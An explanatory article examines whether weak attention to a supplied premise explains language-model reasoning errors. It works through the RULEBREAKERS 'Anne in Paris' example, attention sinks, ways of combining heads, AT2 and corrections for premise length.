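# Does attention to the supplied context explain errors when language models answer from given premises?

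## What the claim says and what attention weights are

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often have to answer from text that comes with the question, such as a contract, a manual or a few stated premises. Sometimes they answer wrongly even though the text contains everything they need. A common explanation is that the model paid too little attention to the sentence that mattered. This can be meant literally, because nearly all of these models have a component called attention, which computes a number for how strongly each piece of text draws on each earlier piece. Anyone with a copy of the model can read those numbers and check whether they were low for the relevant sentence when the answer was wrong.

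### Anne in Paris

Take two premises: "If Anne is in France, then she is not in Paris ..." Does it follow that Anne is not in France?

By the rules of formal logic, it follows that Anne is not in France. The argument has the form "if P, then not Q; Q; therefore not P", a version of modus tollens, and every argument of that form is valid whatever P and Q stand for. A reader who knows where Paris is will reject the conclusion, because Anne is in Paris and therefore in France. Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2025), in *RULEBREAKERS*, built a dataset of such cases, following psychologists who had tried similar ones on people. In the experiments the paper cites, which had between 28 and 80 participants each, people generally avoided the conclusion, and one experiment found that they did so more often when they knew the places.

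"Correct" here means matching what people ordinarily conclude, which is the standard Chan and colleagues use to score models. A logician could object that "no" is the wrong answer, because the premises contradict each other when combined with the fact that Paris is in France, and in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this objection.

Each question has a counterpart with the same form but the opposite correct answer. If Germany replaces France, the conclusion holds, because Anne is in Paris and so is not in Germany, and the correct answer is yes. The counterparts help detect a model that always answers yes or always answers no.

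The hypothesis is that a model that accepts the France conclusion gives too little attention to "Anne is in Paris". Chan and colleagues reason that a model unsure of a place name will treat it as a symbol with no meaning, follow the form of the sentences and overlook the fact that rules out the conclusion. They say that enough attention to that fact is necessary for a correct answer, but not sufficient.

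This can't mean that the model skipped "Anne is in Paris" altogether, because modus tollens needs that sentence too. Nothing follows about where Anne is from "If Anne is in France, then she is not in Paris" alone, so a model that had lost the other sentence ought to answer no to both twins, which happens to be right for France and wrong for Germany. "Anne is in Paris" is therefore the needed premise in the sense that no model can reason its way to both answers without it, but the model that made the error at issue seems to have used the sentence, as a step in a rule. The hypothesis has to be that the model attended to the sentence enough to pick up the form but too little to bring in what Paris is.

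### Using a premise and recalling a fact

The Anne question requires knowing where Anne is, which the prompt supplies, and where Paris is, which the model learned in training. A wrong answer could come from a failure with either, so Chan and colleagues first asked each model to complete sentences such as "Paris is in", and dropped 20 city names for which at least one model did not give the expected country. The remaining errors are therefore unlikely to come from ignorance of geography, but a model that can complete the sentence might still fail to use the fact during another task.

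The distinction matters because some of the clearest evidence linking attention to errors concerns recall. In *Attention Satisfies*, Yuksekgonul, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2023) asked the Llama-2 models questions such as what year a named basketball player was born. The prompt did not contain the answer. When the models got the year wrong, attention to the player's name tended to be weaker. But attention to the name also predicted how famous the player was (a rank correlation of at least 0.65 in all three sizes of model), and the models had learned more about famous players. Weak attention may therefore have been a symptom of having little stored about the person. That explanation applies much less when the prompt states the fact, since the model doesn't need to have learned anything about Anne in advance. The result is only suggestive for supplied premises.

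*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests the opposite extreme, tasks that memory can hardly help with. Its 1,899 tasks use invented or obscure material, such as the legal system of a fictional country, and the prompt contains everything a model needs. The model tested without that material solved under 1% of the tasks. With it, the best of ten leading models from late 2025 still solved only 23.7%, so having the right text in the prompt does not ensure that a model uses it.

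### How attention works

A model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. It then passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to the numbers in every list, and the running total for a token at a given layer is its hidden state. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's hidden state to assign a probability to each possible next token, including "Yes" and "No".

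Two components in each layer add to the hidden states. One works on each token separately. The other, attention, is the only mechanism that mixes information between tokens (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025, *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*). "Anne is in Paris" can therefore affect an answer several words later only through attention, which is a large part of why the hypothesis is attractive.

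Each layer of a model has many attention heads, which run in parallel and have their own learned settings. The smallest Llama 3.1 model has 32 layers with 32 heads each, or 1,024 heads in all, and the largest has 16,128. Each head produces one number for each pair of tokens, so researchers have to decide how to combine these numbers to measure how much attention a model gives to a premise.

The recipe inside a head goes back to *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). From each token's hidden state the head computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update token *i*, it compares the query of *i* with the key of each token *j* by taking their dot product, a single number that grows as the two vectors line up. It divides that number by √*d*, where *d* is the length of the key vectors, to stop scores from growing merely because the vectors are long. Then it converts the scores into weights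 with a function named softmax:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{w \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_w / \sqrt{d})}$$

The result, α, is the attention weight from token *i* to token *j* in that head. The head then multiplies each token's value vector by its weight and sums the products. The model applies one more learned transformation to this sum and adds the output to the hidden state of *i*.

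The denominator of the fraction is the sum of all the possible numerators, so the weights of one head for one token always add up to 1. For example, if a head assigns three tokens scores of 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives them weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the last score rises from 0 to 2 and the others stay the same, the weights become about 0.42, 0.16 and 0.42. The first token loses more than a third of its weight although its score has not changed. More attention to one premise therefore always means less to something else, and a premise may have a low weight only because another token has a high score.

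In some recent models, a head's weights on the text can add up to less than 1. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes an extra learned term at the bottom of the fraction, which lets a head give almost no weight to any token. Other models use softmax attention in only some of their layers. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026) note in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* that 69 of the 93 layers of Kimi K3, a large Chinese model, replace it with a running summary of fixed size. Only the other 24 layers directly show how much weight a premise got. Outsiders can't read the weights of closed models at all, so Chan and colleagues had to leave GPT-4o out of their attention analysis.

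The condition *w* ≤ *i* in the formula is the causal mask, which lets a token draw only on itself and the tokens before it. In the Anne example, the tokens of "If Anne is in France, then she is not in Paris" come first, so their hidden states are the same whatever sentence follows. The clash between the premises can show up only in the hidden states of later tokens, which belong to "Anne is in Paris", the conclusion or the question.

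It also makes the weights harder to interpret. By the middle layers, the hidden state of the second "Paris" may already hold information from the conditional before it, so weight on that token may partly reflect the conditional. The final token can also get information from the premise indirectly, by attending to question tokens that attended to the premise a few layers earlier. The premise can therefore influence the answer even when the weight between the last token and "Anne is in Paris" is low.

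### Attention sinks

In many models, most of the attention goes to a token that carries almost no information, called an attention sink. Barbero and colleagues found that in a typical prompt to the largest Llama 3.1 model, almost 80% of the attention goes to the first token, a standard marker that opens every text. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured an average of 46.7% on the first token in a model of their own, and 83% in one layer.

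Sinks arise fairly naturally because the weights have to add up to 1 even when no token is relevant to what a head does. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) explains that the causal mask makes the first token the obvious place for the surplus weight, since every later token can attend to it and it can attend only to itself. The surplus has little effect on the head's output because the sink's value vector tends to be small. Barbero and colleagues show this in a head of Gemma 7B that responds when the previous token is an apostrophe. The apostrophe has the largest value vector and the opening marker has the smallest. When there is no apostrophe, the head puts its weight on the marker and adds almost nothing to the hidden state.

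So a large weight can carry very little information, and attention weight is not the same as influence on the answer. Sinks also weaken the point about competition, because a premise can gain weight from the sink instead of from other premises. Suppose a head puts 0.80 on the opening marker, 0.12 on the conditional, 0.05 on "Anne is in Paris" and 0.03 on the rest. The weight on "Anne is in Paris" could double to 0.10 if the marker's weight fell to 0.75, with the other weights unchanged.

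Newer designs have reduced sinks but have not removed them everywhere. Qiu and colleagues added a gate, a learned multiplier that can shrink a head's output towards zero, and the first token's share of attention fell from 46.7% to 4.8%. The extra term in gpt-oss is another attempt to reduce sinks. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that a version of this term absorbed the surplus attention in some heads, while the first token still acted as a sink in others. Raw attention figures from two models with different designs are therefore hard to compare, even on the same prompt.

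### What "explains" could mean

"Attention explains the errors" can be a claim about prediction, diagnosis or prevention. People often shift between these meanings, which is part of the reason for the long-running dispute over whether attention weights explain anything. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that research on the internal workings of models often describes correlations as causes. They use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of questions, from lowest to highest: whether A correlates with B, whether changing A changes B, and whether changing A would have changed B for a particular input. Evidence that answers one question is not enough to answer those above it.

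**Prediction.** On this reading, a wrong answer is more likely when attention to the needed premise is low. To show this, researchers need to measure attention on many questions, including some the model got right and some it got wrong. They also need to test the pattern on questions that weren't used to find it, since a few heads in a thousand will match the errors by chance. Ideally, attention should also predict errors better than simpler warning signs do. In the recall study, the attention-based predictor that Yuksekgonul and colleagues built did about as well as the model's confidence in its answer. Attention could predict errors without causing them, since an obscure city name, for example, might lower attention and accuracy separately.

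The diagnostic version of the claim is that low attention distinguishes errors caused by missing the premise from errors caused by mishandling it. Marking answers right or wrong can't separate the two, because both are wrong. Both are also common. Dou and colleagues sorted the failures of their ten models and found that 55% to 66% involved ignoring something in the context and 60% to 66% involved misapplying something. The figures overlap because one answer can do both. They sorted the failures using the written answers and did not look at attention weights.

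A diagnostic claim therefore needs independent evidence that the premise had no effect. One check is to delete "Anne is in Paris" and ask again. If the model still says that Anne is not in France, the sentence had no effect on the answer, and attention to it should have been low. If the answer changes, the sentence produced the wrong answer, so it is incorrect to say that the model missed it.

**Prevention.** On this reading, more attention to the premise would have produced the correct answer. Only an intervention can test this, by raising the weight on the premise, changing as little else as possible, and checking whether the answers improve. Because the extra weight is taken from other tokens, the test needs a comparison in which a different sentence gets the same boost. It also needs the Germany twin, to detect an edit that merely makes the model answer "no" more often. By Joshi and colleagues'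 account, even a successful test would show only that the edit changes answers on the prompts tested, not that low attention was the mechanism behind the errors.

Attention weights might predict errors even if raising the weights would not prevent them, and the reverse is also possible. If a model gives "Anne is in Paris" the same inadequate weight every time, that weight can't predict which answers will be wrong, because it never varies, but raising it might correct many of them. Extra weight might also correct an answer that went wrong for some other reason, much as underlining a sentence can help a reader who had already read it.

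## Measuring how much attention a premise receives

All of these tests require a single figure for how much attention the model gave to "Anne is in Paris", but a model computes many separate attention weights. In a prompt of 60 tokens, each head computes 1,830 weights, one for each token paired with itself or an earlier token. The smallest Llama 3.1 model has 1,024 heads, so it computes almost 1.9 million weights in total. Which weights researchers use and how they combine them can reverse a test's result.

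For one head, and one token *i* from which to read, the usual starting point is the attention share of the premise *P*, which is the sum of the weights on its tokens:

$$S_i(P) = \sum_{j \in P} \alpha_{ij}$$

If the head gives "Anne", "is", "in" and "Paris" weights of 0.01, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.06, the premise's share is their sum, 0.10. Yuksekgonul and colleagues, in their study of recall, used the largest weight instead, which would be 0.06 here. A sum tends to be larger for longer premises, so it needs to be corrected for length.

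### Where to read from

When the answer is a single word, the obvious place to measure attention from is the last token of the prompt, because the model computes the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" from that token's hidden state. Yuksekgonul and colleagues measure it there. Measuring from the answer token instead is an easy mistake. The model computes that token's attention weights only after selecting the answer, to predict the next token, so they can't explain the choice.

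In a longer answer, attention to the premise can be measured at many token positions. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) averaged attention over all the tokens of a generated sentence. That is reasonable for a sentence in a summary, but an average over a long answer can hide a brief rise in attention to the premise. Suppose a model writes 200 tokens of reasoning, and the premise receives a 0.30 share of attention at two of them and 0.01 at the others. The average is about 0.013, compared with 0.010 for a model whose share is 0.01 at every token.

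Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, gave models logic puzzles in which letters stood for facts, with worked examples of how to write out each step. To pick out the tokens that matter, they looked for those in the correct solution to which the models gave a low probability. Most of these belonged to three decisions: which premise to use, whether to add another premise, and which rule to apply. Most of the other tokens were fixed syntax or followed from what came before. Attention at the token just before a decision should therefore be more informative than average attention over the whole solution. But decisions are much harder to locate in free-form reasoning.

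### Combining the heads

Even when attention is measured from a single position, each head has its own attention share. The simplest way to combine these shares is to average them over all heads in all layers, but this can fail badly when only a few heads attend to the premise.

Suppose a model has 1,024 attention heads, and one of them looks up where Anne is. When that head works, it gives the premise "Anne is in Paris" 0.60 of its attention, and when it fails, it gives the premise 0.02. A second head always gives the premise 0.70 because it attends to whatever is in that part of the prompt. The other 1,022 heads give the premise 0.02 each.

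| Way of combining the heads | The lookup works | The lookup fails |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.0212 | 0.0207 |
| Maximum | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| The lookup head alone | 0.60 | 0.02 |

The share in the lookup head falls by a factor of 30, but the average falls by less than 3%. Irrelevant changes can easily move the average by more than that. If a different first name raised the share in 100 of the idle heads from 0.02 to 0.03, the average would move by 0.0010, nearly twice as much as it moves when the lookup fails. The maximum is no better here, because it always comes from the second head. Among a thousand heads, there will often be one that gives a large weight to any given sentence for reasons unrelated to its content.

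Averaging attention across heads works better than selecting a few heads when many heads attend to the same premise, because the average combines many small signals that the selection would miss. Whether many heads do this depends on the model and the task, and a researcher can't tell from the average alone.

### Retrieval heads

If only a few heads retrieve information from the prompt, it makes sense to measure only those. Wu and colleagues, who introduced the term "retrieval heads", searched for them by hiding a short answer in a long, irrelevant text and asking the model for it. As *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) explains, a head counts as copying a token when its largest attention weight falls on that token in the prompt and the model writes the same token. A head's retrieval score is the fraction of the hidden answer that it copies, so a head that copies 7 tokens of a 10-token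 answer scores 0.7. Researchers then keep the heads that score above some threshold, typically under 5% of all heads according to *DySCO* (2026).

This test fits the Anne question poorly because the correct answer is "No", a word that appears in neither premise. Chan and colleagues ended some of their prompts with "Answer Yes or No only", and in those a head that copies the answer would attend to the instruction rather than to either premise. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) argues more generally that a copying test can miss heads that help with paraphrase or reasoning, and cites evidence that heads chosen by copying carry over poorly from one subject area to another. Its alternative, QRHead, selects heads by how much attention flows from the question to the context in realistic tasks. That is closer to what a test with premises needs, although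 a head can still attend to the right sentence without affecting the answer.

Averaging over all heads also distorts comparisons between models with different numbers of heads. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) compared models with the same number of attention parameters, divided into either fewer, wider heads or more, narrower ones. Both kinds of model had about the same number of retrieval heads, so retrieval heads made up a larger proportion of the total in the models with wider heads. If two models each had 20 heads that attended equally strongly to a premise, but one had 500 heads in total and the other 1,000, those 20 heads would add twice as much to the plain average in the first model. The first model would then appear to attend more to the premise.

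### Weight and contribution

Even in the right head, as attention sinks show, a large weight can add little to the hidden state if the token's value vector is small. Using the symbols of the attention formula, with *v* for the value vector and *W* for the learned transformation that follows, the contribution of token *j* to token *i* through one head is

$$c_{ij} = \alpha_{ij}\, v_j W$$

This is a list of numbers, and researchers usually report its size as the vector length, ‖*c*‖. Suppose a head gives the opening marker a weight of 0.80 and "Paris" a weight of 0.05. If their transformed value vectors have lengths of 0.1 and 4, their contributions have lengths of 0.08 and 0.20. The marker's contribution is less than half as large as that of "Paris", although its weight is sixteen times as large.

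Yuksekgonul and colleagues used these lengths to compare attention with accuracy in recall. Lengths handle sinks much better than raw weights do, but they ignore direction. Two heads can add large vectors that cancel each other, or a head can add a large vector that has no bearing on the choice between "Yes" and "No". A related method, value zeroing, sets a token's value vector to zero and measures how much the hidden states change. It measures an actual change in the model, but the hidden states can change without changing the answer. Inseq's *v0.6.0* release made value zeroing available for chosen heads and layers.

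### Indirect routes

Information from a premise can also reach the last token through other tokens. Suppose that in layer 5, the question mark near the end of the prompt places 0.40 of its attention on the premise. In layer 20, the last token places 0.50 of its attention on the question mark and only 0.01 on the premise. Measuring the last token's attention to the premise in layer 20 would give 0.01 and miss the route through the question mark.

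Attention rollout, a method from 2020, is meant to account for such routes. It multiplies the weights along each route (here 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.20) and adds the products. But it treats every weight as the fraction of information passed along, and attention sinks show that this is wrong. It also often spreads importance so widely over the prompt that the decisive tokens are hard to find.

Nguyen and colleagues found experimental evidence that models work in stages. They made pairs of puzzles that differed only in a fact, a rule, or a premise already chosen, where the difference changed the correct next step. They then ran a model on the altered puzzle and replaced the output of one attention head with its output on the original. If this pushed the model back towards its original choice, the head carried relevant information.

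In all five models, the heads that seemed important were in fairly early layers when the replacement was made at the words that differed between the two puzzles, and in later layers when it was made at the token just before the decision. In Llama 3.1 8B, changing the output of a head in layer 10 affected a head in layer 14 that helps match rules against known facts, though the effect may have passed through other components.

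At the decision position, replacing the top 30 of the 1,024 heads restored nearly all of the model's original preference when it was choosing a premise or a rule. Replacing the heads that read facts and rules from the prompt generally restored much less. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that many heads read the same information and can substitute for one another. If so, a low attention weight in one reading head is weak evidence that the model did not read the premise. Attention from the last token is also limited as evidence, because it may show only how the model collects information that earlier heads have already processed.

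A model that reasons in writing can also restate "Anne is in Paris" in its own words and attend to the restatement. Its attention to the original sentence may then be low when it answers. Cohen-Wang and colleagues accounted for this by measuring attention to the model's intermediate reasoning as well as to the supplied text.

### Gradients and removal

Some measures avoid the problem of routes by relating the premise directly to the answer. Input × gradient starts from a token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it before the first layer. The gradient says how fast the output, such as the score for "Yes", would change with a small change in each of these numbers. Multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results gives

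$$s_j = e_j \cdot \frac{\partial y}{\partial e_j}$$

where *e* is the embedding and *y* the output. With an embedding of (2, −1) and a gradient of (0.3, 0.1), the score is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. This estimates how much of *y* would disappear if the embedding shrank to zero, and it includes every route through the model.

The estimate assumes that the slope stays the same all the way to zero, but in a deep network it generally doesn't, so the estimate can be far off for a premise that matters a great deal. The estimate can also lose its sign. According to Inseq's *Data Classes*, a documentation page for the library that Chan and colleagues used, the default is to take the length of the list of products, treated as a vector, rather than their sum. This gives about 0.61 in the example and can never give a negative number. It therefore doesn't distinguish a token that pushes the model towards "Yes"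 from one that pushes it towards "No", which is the difference at issue in the Anne question.

Input × gradient and attention can also contradict each other. Chan and colleagues calculated a score ratio for six models by dividing the importance per token of the second premise ("Anne is in Paris") by that of the first. The ratio was above 1 in every model when they measured importance by attention (1.04 to 1.83), but below 1 in every model when they used input × gradient (0.66 to 0.83).

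The most direct measure is to delete the premise, ask again and record how far the probability of the original answer falls. Cohen-Wang and colleagues define influence this way, and it is a sensible standard for judging measures that need less computation. However, if the prompt states the same fact twice, removing either statement may change nothing, even though the model used both. Removing a premise also changes the problem, since the conditional alone doesn't determine an answer. How the premise is removed matters too. Deleting the words shifts every later token to an earlier position, whereas Cohen-Wang and colleagues left the words in place and blocked all attention to them. Most importantly, removal measures influence rather than correct use, so a premise that helped produce a wrong answer also gets a high score.

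### Learning which heads to trust

Removal needs at least one extra run of the model for every premise, and attention weights come almost free. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* combines the two by using removals to find out which heads are informative. The method, named AT2, gives each head *h* a coefficient θ and scores a premise by

$$\text{score}(P) = \sum_{h} \theta_h\, \bar{S}^{\,h}(P)$$

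where the last term is the premise's attention share in that head, averaged over the generated tokens. If all the coefficients are equal, the score is just a plain average, and that is where training starts.

To train the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues took 2,000 examples and removed about half of the source tokens at random, 32 times for each example. Each time, they recorded how probable the model's original answer still was. They then adjusted the coefficients until the scores predicted the effects of these removals as well as possible. Training takes about as much computation as 64,000 runs of the model, but it happens only once. Scoring a new answer takes less than half as long as a single run.

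They tested AT2 on Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-3.5-mini with four datasets of news summaries and questions about documents, and on a DeepSeek reasoning model with two more datasets, using 400 examples from each. One test removed the five highest-scoring pieces of text and measured how far the log-probability of the answer fell. The other removed random sets of pieces and checked whether the scores correctly ranked the effects. AT2 consistently beat the plain average and a gradient-based score. It performed about as well as a method that fits a new model of influence for each answer, which takes at least 32 extra runs per answer.

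Averaging attention over all heads can obscure a head that attends to the relevant premise. Asked for a kicker's shortest field goal in an American football match, Phi-3.5-mini correctly gave 21 yards and listed all three distances, 27, 21 and 25. One head in layer 19 attended strongly to those three numbers in the match report, while heads in layers 6 and 25 attended to apparently unrelated words. When attention was averaged over all heads, a seemingly arbitrary token scored highest, whereas AT2 identified tokens related to the answer.

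How poorly the plain average performs depends on the model. It did particularly poorly on Phi-3.5-mini, and in earlier work by the same group it came close to removal-based methods for some models but not for others. The location of the useful heads also varies. The largest coefficients cluster in the middle layers in Phi-3.5-mini but are spread more evenly in the Llama and DeepSeek models, so a rule such as "use the middle layers" won't work for all of them. Within one model the coefficients seem fairly stable, since training on general instructions worked about as well as training on the task in question.

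Keeping only the passages with the highest AT2 scores also improved answers to questions that require facts from two passages among several irrelevant ones, and it helped more than selecting passages with the plain average. This is good evidence that a weighted combination of heads can identify text that matters. The tests did not include one-word answers to short logical arguments, so they are weaker evidence about those, and the coefficients might need retraining.

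Yuksekgonul and colleagues also learned a coefficient for each head, but they fitted theirs to predict which answers were correct. This is reasonable for building an error detector, but a head can then get a large coefficient because its attention correlates with anything that accompanies errors, such as the obscurity of a name. AT2 learns its coefficients without using labels for which answers are correct. If AT2 scores for the needed premise were lower on wrong answers, the link would therefore be a finding about the model and not a product of how the researchers built the measure.

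### What the Inseq library does by default

Chan and colleagues computed both of their importance scores with version 0.7.0 of Inseq, an open-source library for measuring how much each token matters to a model's output. Its attention method collects one raw weight for every layer and head. By default, the library's published code then takes a plain mean over heads and layers. It also rescales the results, which does not change the ratio between two premises' scores.

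If Chan and colleagues kept this default, their attention ratios rest on the kind of average that Cohen-Wang and colleagues found unreliable. This especially affects comparisons between models, because the average is a better guide to some models than to others. It did poorly on Phi-3.5-mini, which belongs to the same family as the two Phi-3 models in RULEBREAKERS. Those two had the lowest attention ratios of the six models tested. They may have given the second premise less attention than the other models did, or a plain average may be a poor guide to what Phi models use.

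Inseq can produce quite different figures depending on how the scores are combined. An early version of its code for *attention attribution* averaged only the heads of the last layer by default. To merge the tokens of a sentence into one score, Inseq by default takes the value furthest from zero, whereas Chan and colleagues averaged the token scores. For a sentence whose four tokens score 0.01, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.06, Inseq's default gives 0.06 and the average is 0.025.

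### What a study needs to state

"The model gave the premise 2% of its attention" means little unless the researchers also report the token from which they measured attention, the layers and heads they included, and how they combined heads and tokens. They also need to say whether they used raw weights or contributions, and how they accounted for attention sinks and the length of the premise. If they selected heads or learned coefficients, they need to name the data they used, which should not include the questions on which they compare right and wrong answers. If any of these choices were set by a library, they should also report its version and settings.

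For the Anne question, an adequate description might be "the attention share of 'Anne is in Paris' at the last prompt token, averaged over 30 heads that we chose by removal tests on other questions". Another researcher could repeat that measurement, compare it with the same measurement for "If Anne is in France, then she is not in Paris", and check whether removing either sentence changes the answer.

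## Correcting for the length of the premise

A longer premise gets more attention even from a head that weights every token equally. "If Anne is in France, then she is not in Paris" is about 12 tokens long, and "Anne is in Paris" is about 5, including its full stop. If all the scores in a prompt of *T* tokens are equal, softmax gives each token a weight of 1/*T*, so a premise of *n* tokens gets a share of *n*/*T*. In a 60-token prompt, that is 0.20 for the conditional and 0.083 for "Anne is in Paris". Someone comparing these raw shares might conclude that the model had neglected "Anne is in Paris", when the difference comes only from length.

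Dhara and Sheth (2026), in *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models*, use the same arithmetic for their null model. They placed a passage of up to 256 tokens containing the answer in prompts of 256 to 2,048 tokens, so its expected share of attention falls from 1 to 0.125. They suggest that the chance of success on a question requiring *k* pieces of evidence is roughly proportional to the *k*th power of that share. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 57.5% to 30.5% on HotpotQA, which requires combining several pieces of evidence, but only from 63.5% to 57.0% on SQuAD, which requires one. The formula correctly predicts a larger drop on HotpotQA, but it also predicts an eightfold drop on SQuAD, far more than was observed. Either the model does not spread its attention evenly or its accuracy does not follow the share. The results can't show which, because Dhara and Sheth did not measure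 attention.

Other evidence suggests that models attend to tokens very unevenly. *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition* (2026) ranked the tokens of 2,048-token web texts by attention and estimated how many a model needs to keep its prediction loss within 5% of the full-context figure. A Llama model needed 57 tokens, a Qwen model 78 and a Gemma model 504. Uniform attention is therefore a convenient baseline, but models don't normally read this way. A needed premise ought to be among the few tokens that matter, so it should receive more than the uniform level of attention.

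### The formulas

Let *S*(*P*) be the attention share of a premise *P*, *n* its number of tokens and *T* the number of tokens in the prompt. Dividing the share by the length gives per-token attention:

$$A(P) = \frac{S(P)}{n_P}$$

This correction makes premises of different lengths comparable within one prompt, but the uncorrected share is closer to what a head computes, because the head adds up weighted value vectors without dividing by sentence length. The share is enough when the premise doesn't change, as when a researcher compares attention to "Anne is in Paris" in the France and Germany versions of the question.

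To compare two premises in the same prompt, researchers can divide one per-token figure by the other:

$$R = \frac{S(P_2)/n_2}{S(P_1)/n_1}$$

The score ratio in RULEBREAKERS has this form. *When Language Overrules* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of ratio to compare attention to text with attention to images, audio and other inputs. Prompt length and anything else that scales both shares equally cancel out. But the ratio can't show that a model gave both premises very little attention.

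Attention lift compares the share of a premise with the share that uniform attention would give it:

$$\text{lift}(P) = \frac{S(P)}{n_P/T} = \frac{T \cdot S(P)}{n_P}$$

A lift of 1 matches uniform attention, and a lift of 2 is twice that. Lift is useful for comparing prompts of different lengths, because per-token attention falls when more tokens share the same total. Within one prompt, the ratio of two lifts equals the ratio of the two per-token figures, so lift adds a baseline but does not change the comparison.

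These formulas all assume that attention should rise in proportion to length. A regression can estimate the relationship instead. For question *k*, let *w* be 1 if the model answered wrongly and 0 if it answered correctly:

$$\log S_k = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log n_k + \beta_2 w_k + \varepsilon_k$$

The coefficient β₂ measures how attention differs between wrong and right answers when the premises are equally long, and ε is the variation not explained by the other terms. β₁ would be 1 if doubling the length doubled the share, and 0 if length made no difference. Dividing by length amounts to assuming that β₁ is 1. If it is actually 0.5, doubling a premise's length raises its share by 41% but lowers its per-token attention by 29%. If the harder questions also had longer premises, per-token attention would then be lower on wrong answers because of length alone.

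Regression therefore suits a study of many questions whose premises vary in length, and it can include other variables such as position. It gives a poor estimate of the effect of length when all the questions come from one template, because the premises are then nearly the same length.

### One prompt, several verdicts

Suppose a 60-token prompt contains a 12-token premise and a 5-token premise. The first token receives 0.50 of the attention, the long premise 0.12 and the short premise 0.08. The other 42 tokens share the remaining 0.30.

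| Part of the prompt | Tokens | Share | Per token | Lift | Lift without the first token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 1 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 30.00 | – |
| Long premise | 12 | 0.12 | 0.010 | 0.60 | 1.18 |
| Short premise | 5 | 0.08 | 0.016 | 0.96 | 1.89 |
| Everything else | 42 | 0.30 | 0.007 | 0.43 | 0.84 |

The short premise gets two thirds of the long premise's share of attention, but 1.6 times as much attention per token. Its lift is 0.08 ÷ (5/60) = 0.96, so it gets slightly less attention than it would if attention were uniform.

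Excluding the first token means dividing each remaining share by 0.50, so that the shares add up to 1 again, and counting 59 tokens instead of 60. The short premise then has a share of 0.16 and a lift of 0.16 ÷ (5/59) = 1.89. The ratio between the premises is still 1.6, because the exclusion scales both equally.

So the short premise is under-attended compared with the long premise's total, slightly under-attended compared with uniform attention over the whole prompt, and well attended compared with uniform attention over the other 59 tokens. All three calculations are correct, but "under-attended" is meaningless without a stated baseline. The most important baseline for explaining errors is a fourth one, the attention that the same premise gets when the model answers correctly.

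### Removing attention sinks

A lift below 1 is almost guaranteed for an ordinary token when a sink takes half the attention. Lifts, weighted by the number of tokens, always average exactly 1. In the example the first token has a lift of 30, which leaves the other 59 tokens with an average of about 0.51. If a sink takes a share *s*, excluding it multiplies every other lift by

$$\frac{1}{1-s} \cdot \frac{T-1}{T}$$

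Excluding the first token matters when comparing models. The gate that Qiu and colleagues added to their model cut the first token's share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8%. A premise in a 60-token prompt could have a lift of 1.5 both with and without the gate once the first token is excluded. With the first token included, its lift would be 0.81 without the gate and 1.45 with it. The premise would then seem to get less attention than its length predicts in the original model and more in the gated one, although both divide their remaining attention in the same way.

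*Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)* (2025), a study of how models refer to objects in images, deals with the sink by setting attention to the opening marker to zero before averaging over layers. For lift, the other weights should then be rescaled to add up to 1. In the worked example, the short premise has a lift of 1.89 with rescaling but only 0.94 without it, which is practically the same as before the first token was zeroed.

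Sinks can also occur in the middle of a prompt. In *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge which of two responses was better and measured attention from the verdict to the tokens of each response. In one Llama 3 model, the first token of a response received 12.55% of the attention on that response, and the next token received 3.35%. The responses averaged roughly 235 to 270 tokens, so uniform attention would have given each token about 0.4%. In another Llama 3 model, the first token received 8.25%.

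Huang and colleagues reset the weight of that first token to the average and rescaled the rest. This works well for ranking the tokens within a response, but it would not correct the total for a premise, because the rescaling moves the surplus to the premise's other tokens. A study of premises would have to leave the surplus out, since in a five-token sentence such as "Anne is in Paris", a surplus on "Anne" could make up much of the sentence's share of attention.

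### The RULEBREAKERS ratios

Chan and colleagues published their attention ratios with and without the correction for length. The last column below divides one by the other to estimate how many times as long the first premise is in each model's tokens. The result is approximate because the published figures are averages of many ratios.

| Model | Corrected ratio | Uncorrected ratio | Implied length ratio |
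|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 1.829 | 0.991 | 1.85 |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.618 | 0.877 | 1.84 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 1.558 | 0.815 | 1.91 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.397 | 0.771 | 1.81 |
| Phi-3-medium | 1.065 | 0.589 | 1.81 |
| Phi-3-mini | 1.037 | 0.572 | 1.81 |

In every model, the factual premise ("Anne is in Paris") gets less total attention than the conditional but more attention per token. Llama-3-8B gives the two premises almost equal total attention, but it gives the factual premise 1.8 times as much per token.

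The correction does not change the order of the six models. They all receive the same sentences, so it multiplies each ratio by nearly the same number, between 1.81 and 1.91. For input × gradient, where the models' ratios are closer together, the order shifts slightly. Phi-3-mini is fifth with the correction and tied with Gemma for third without it.

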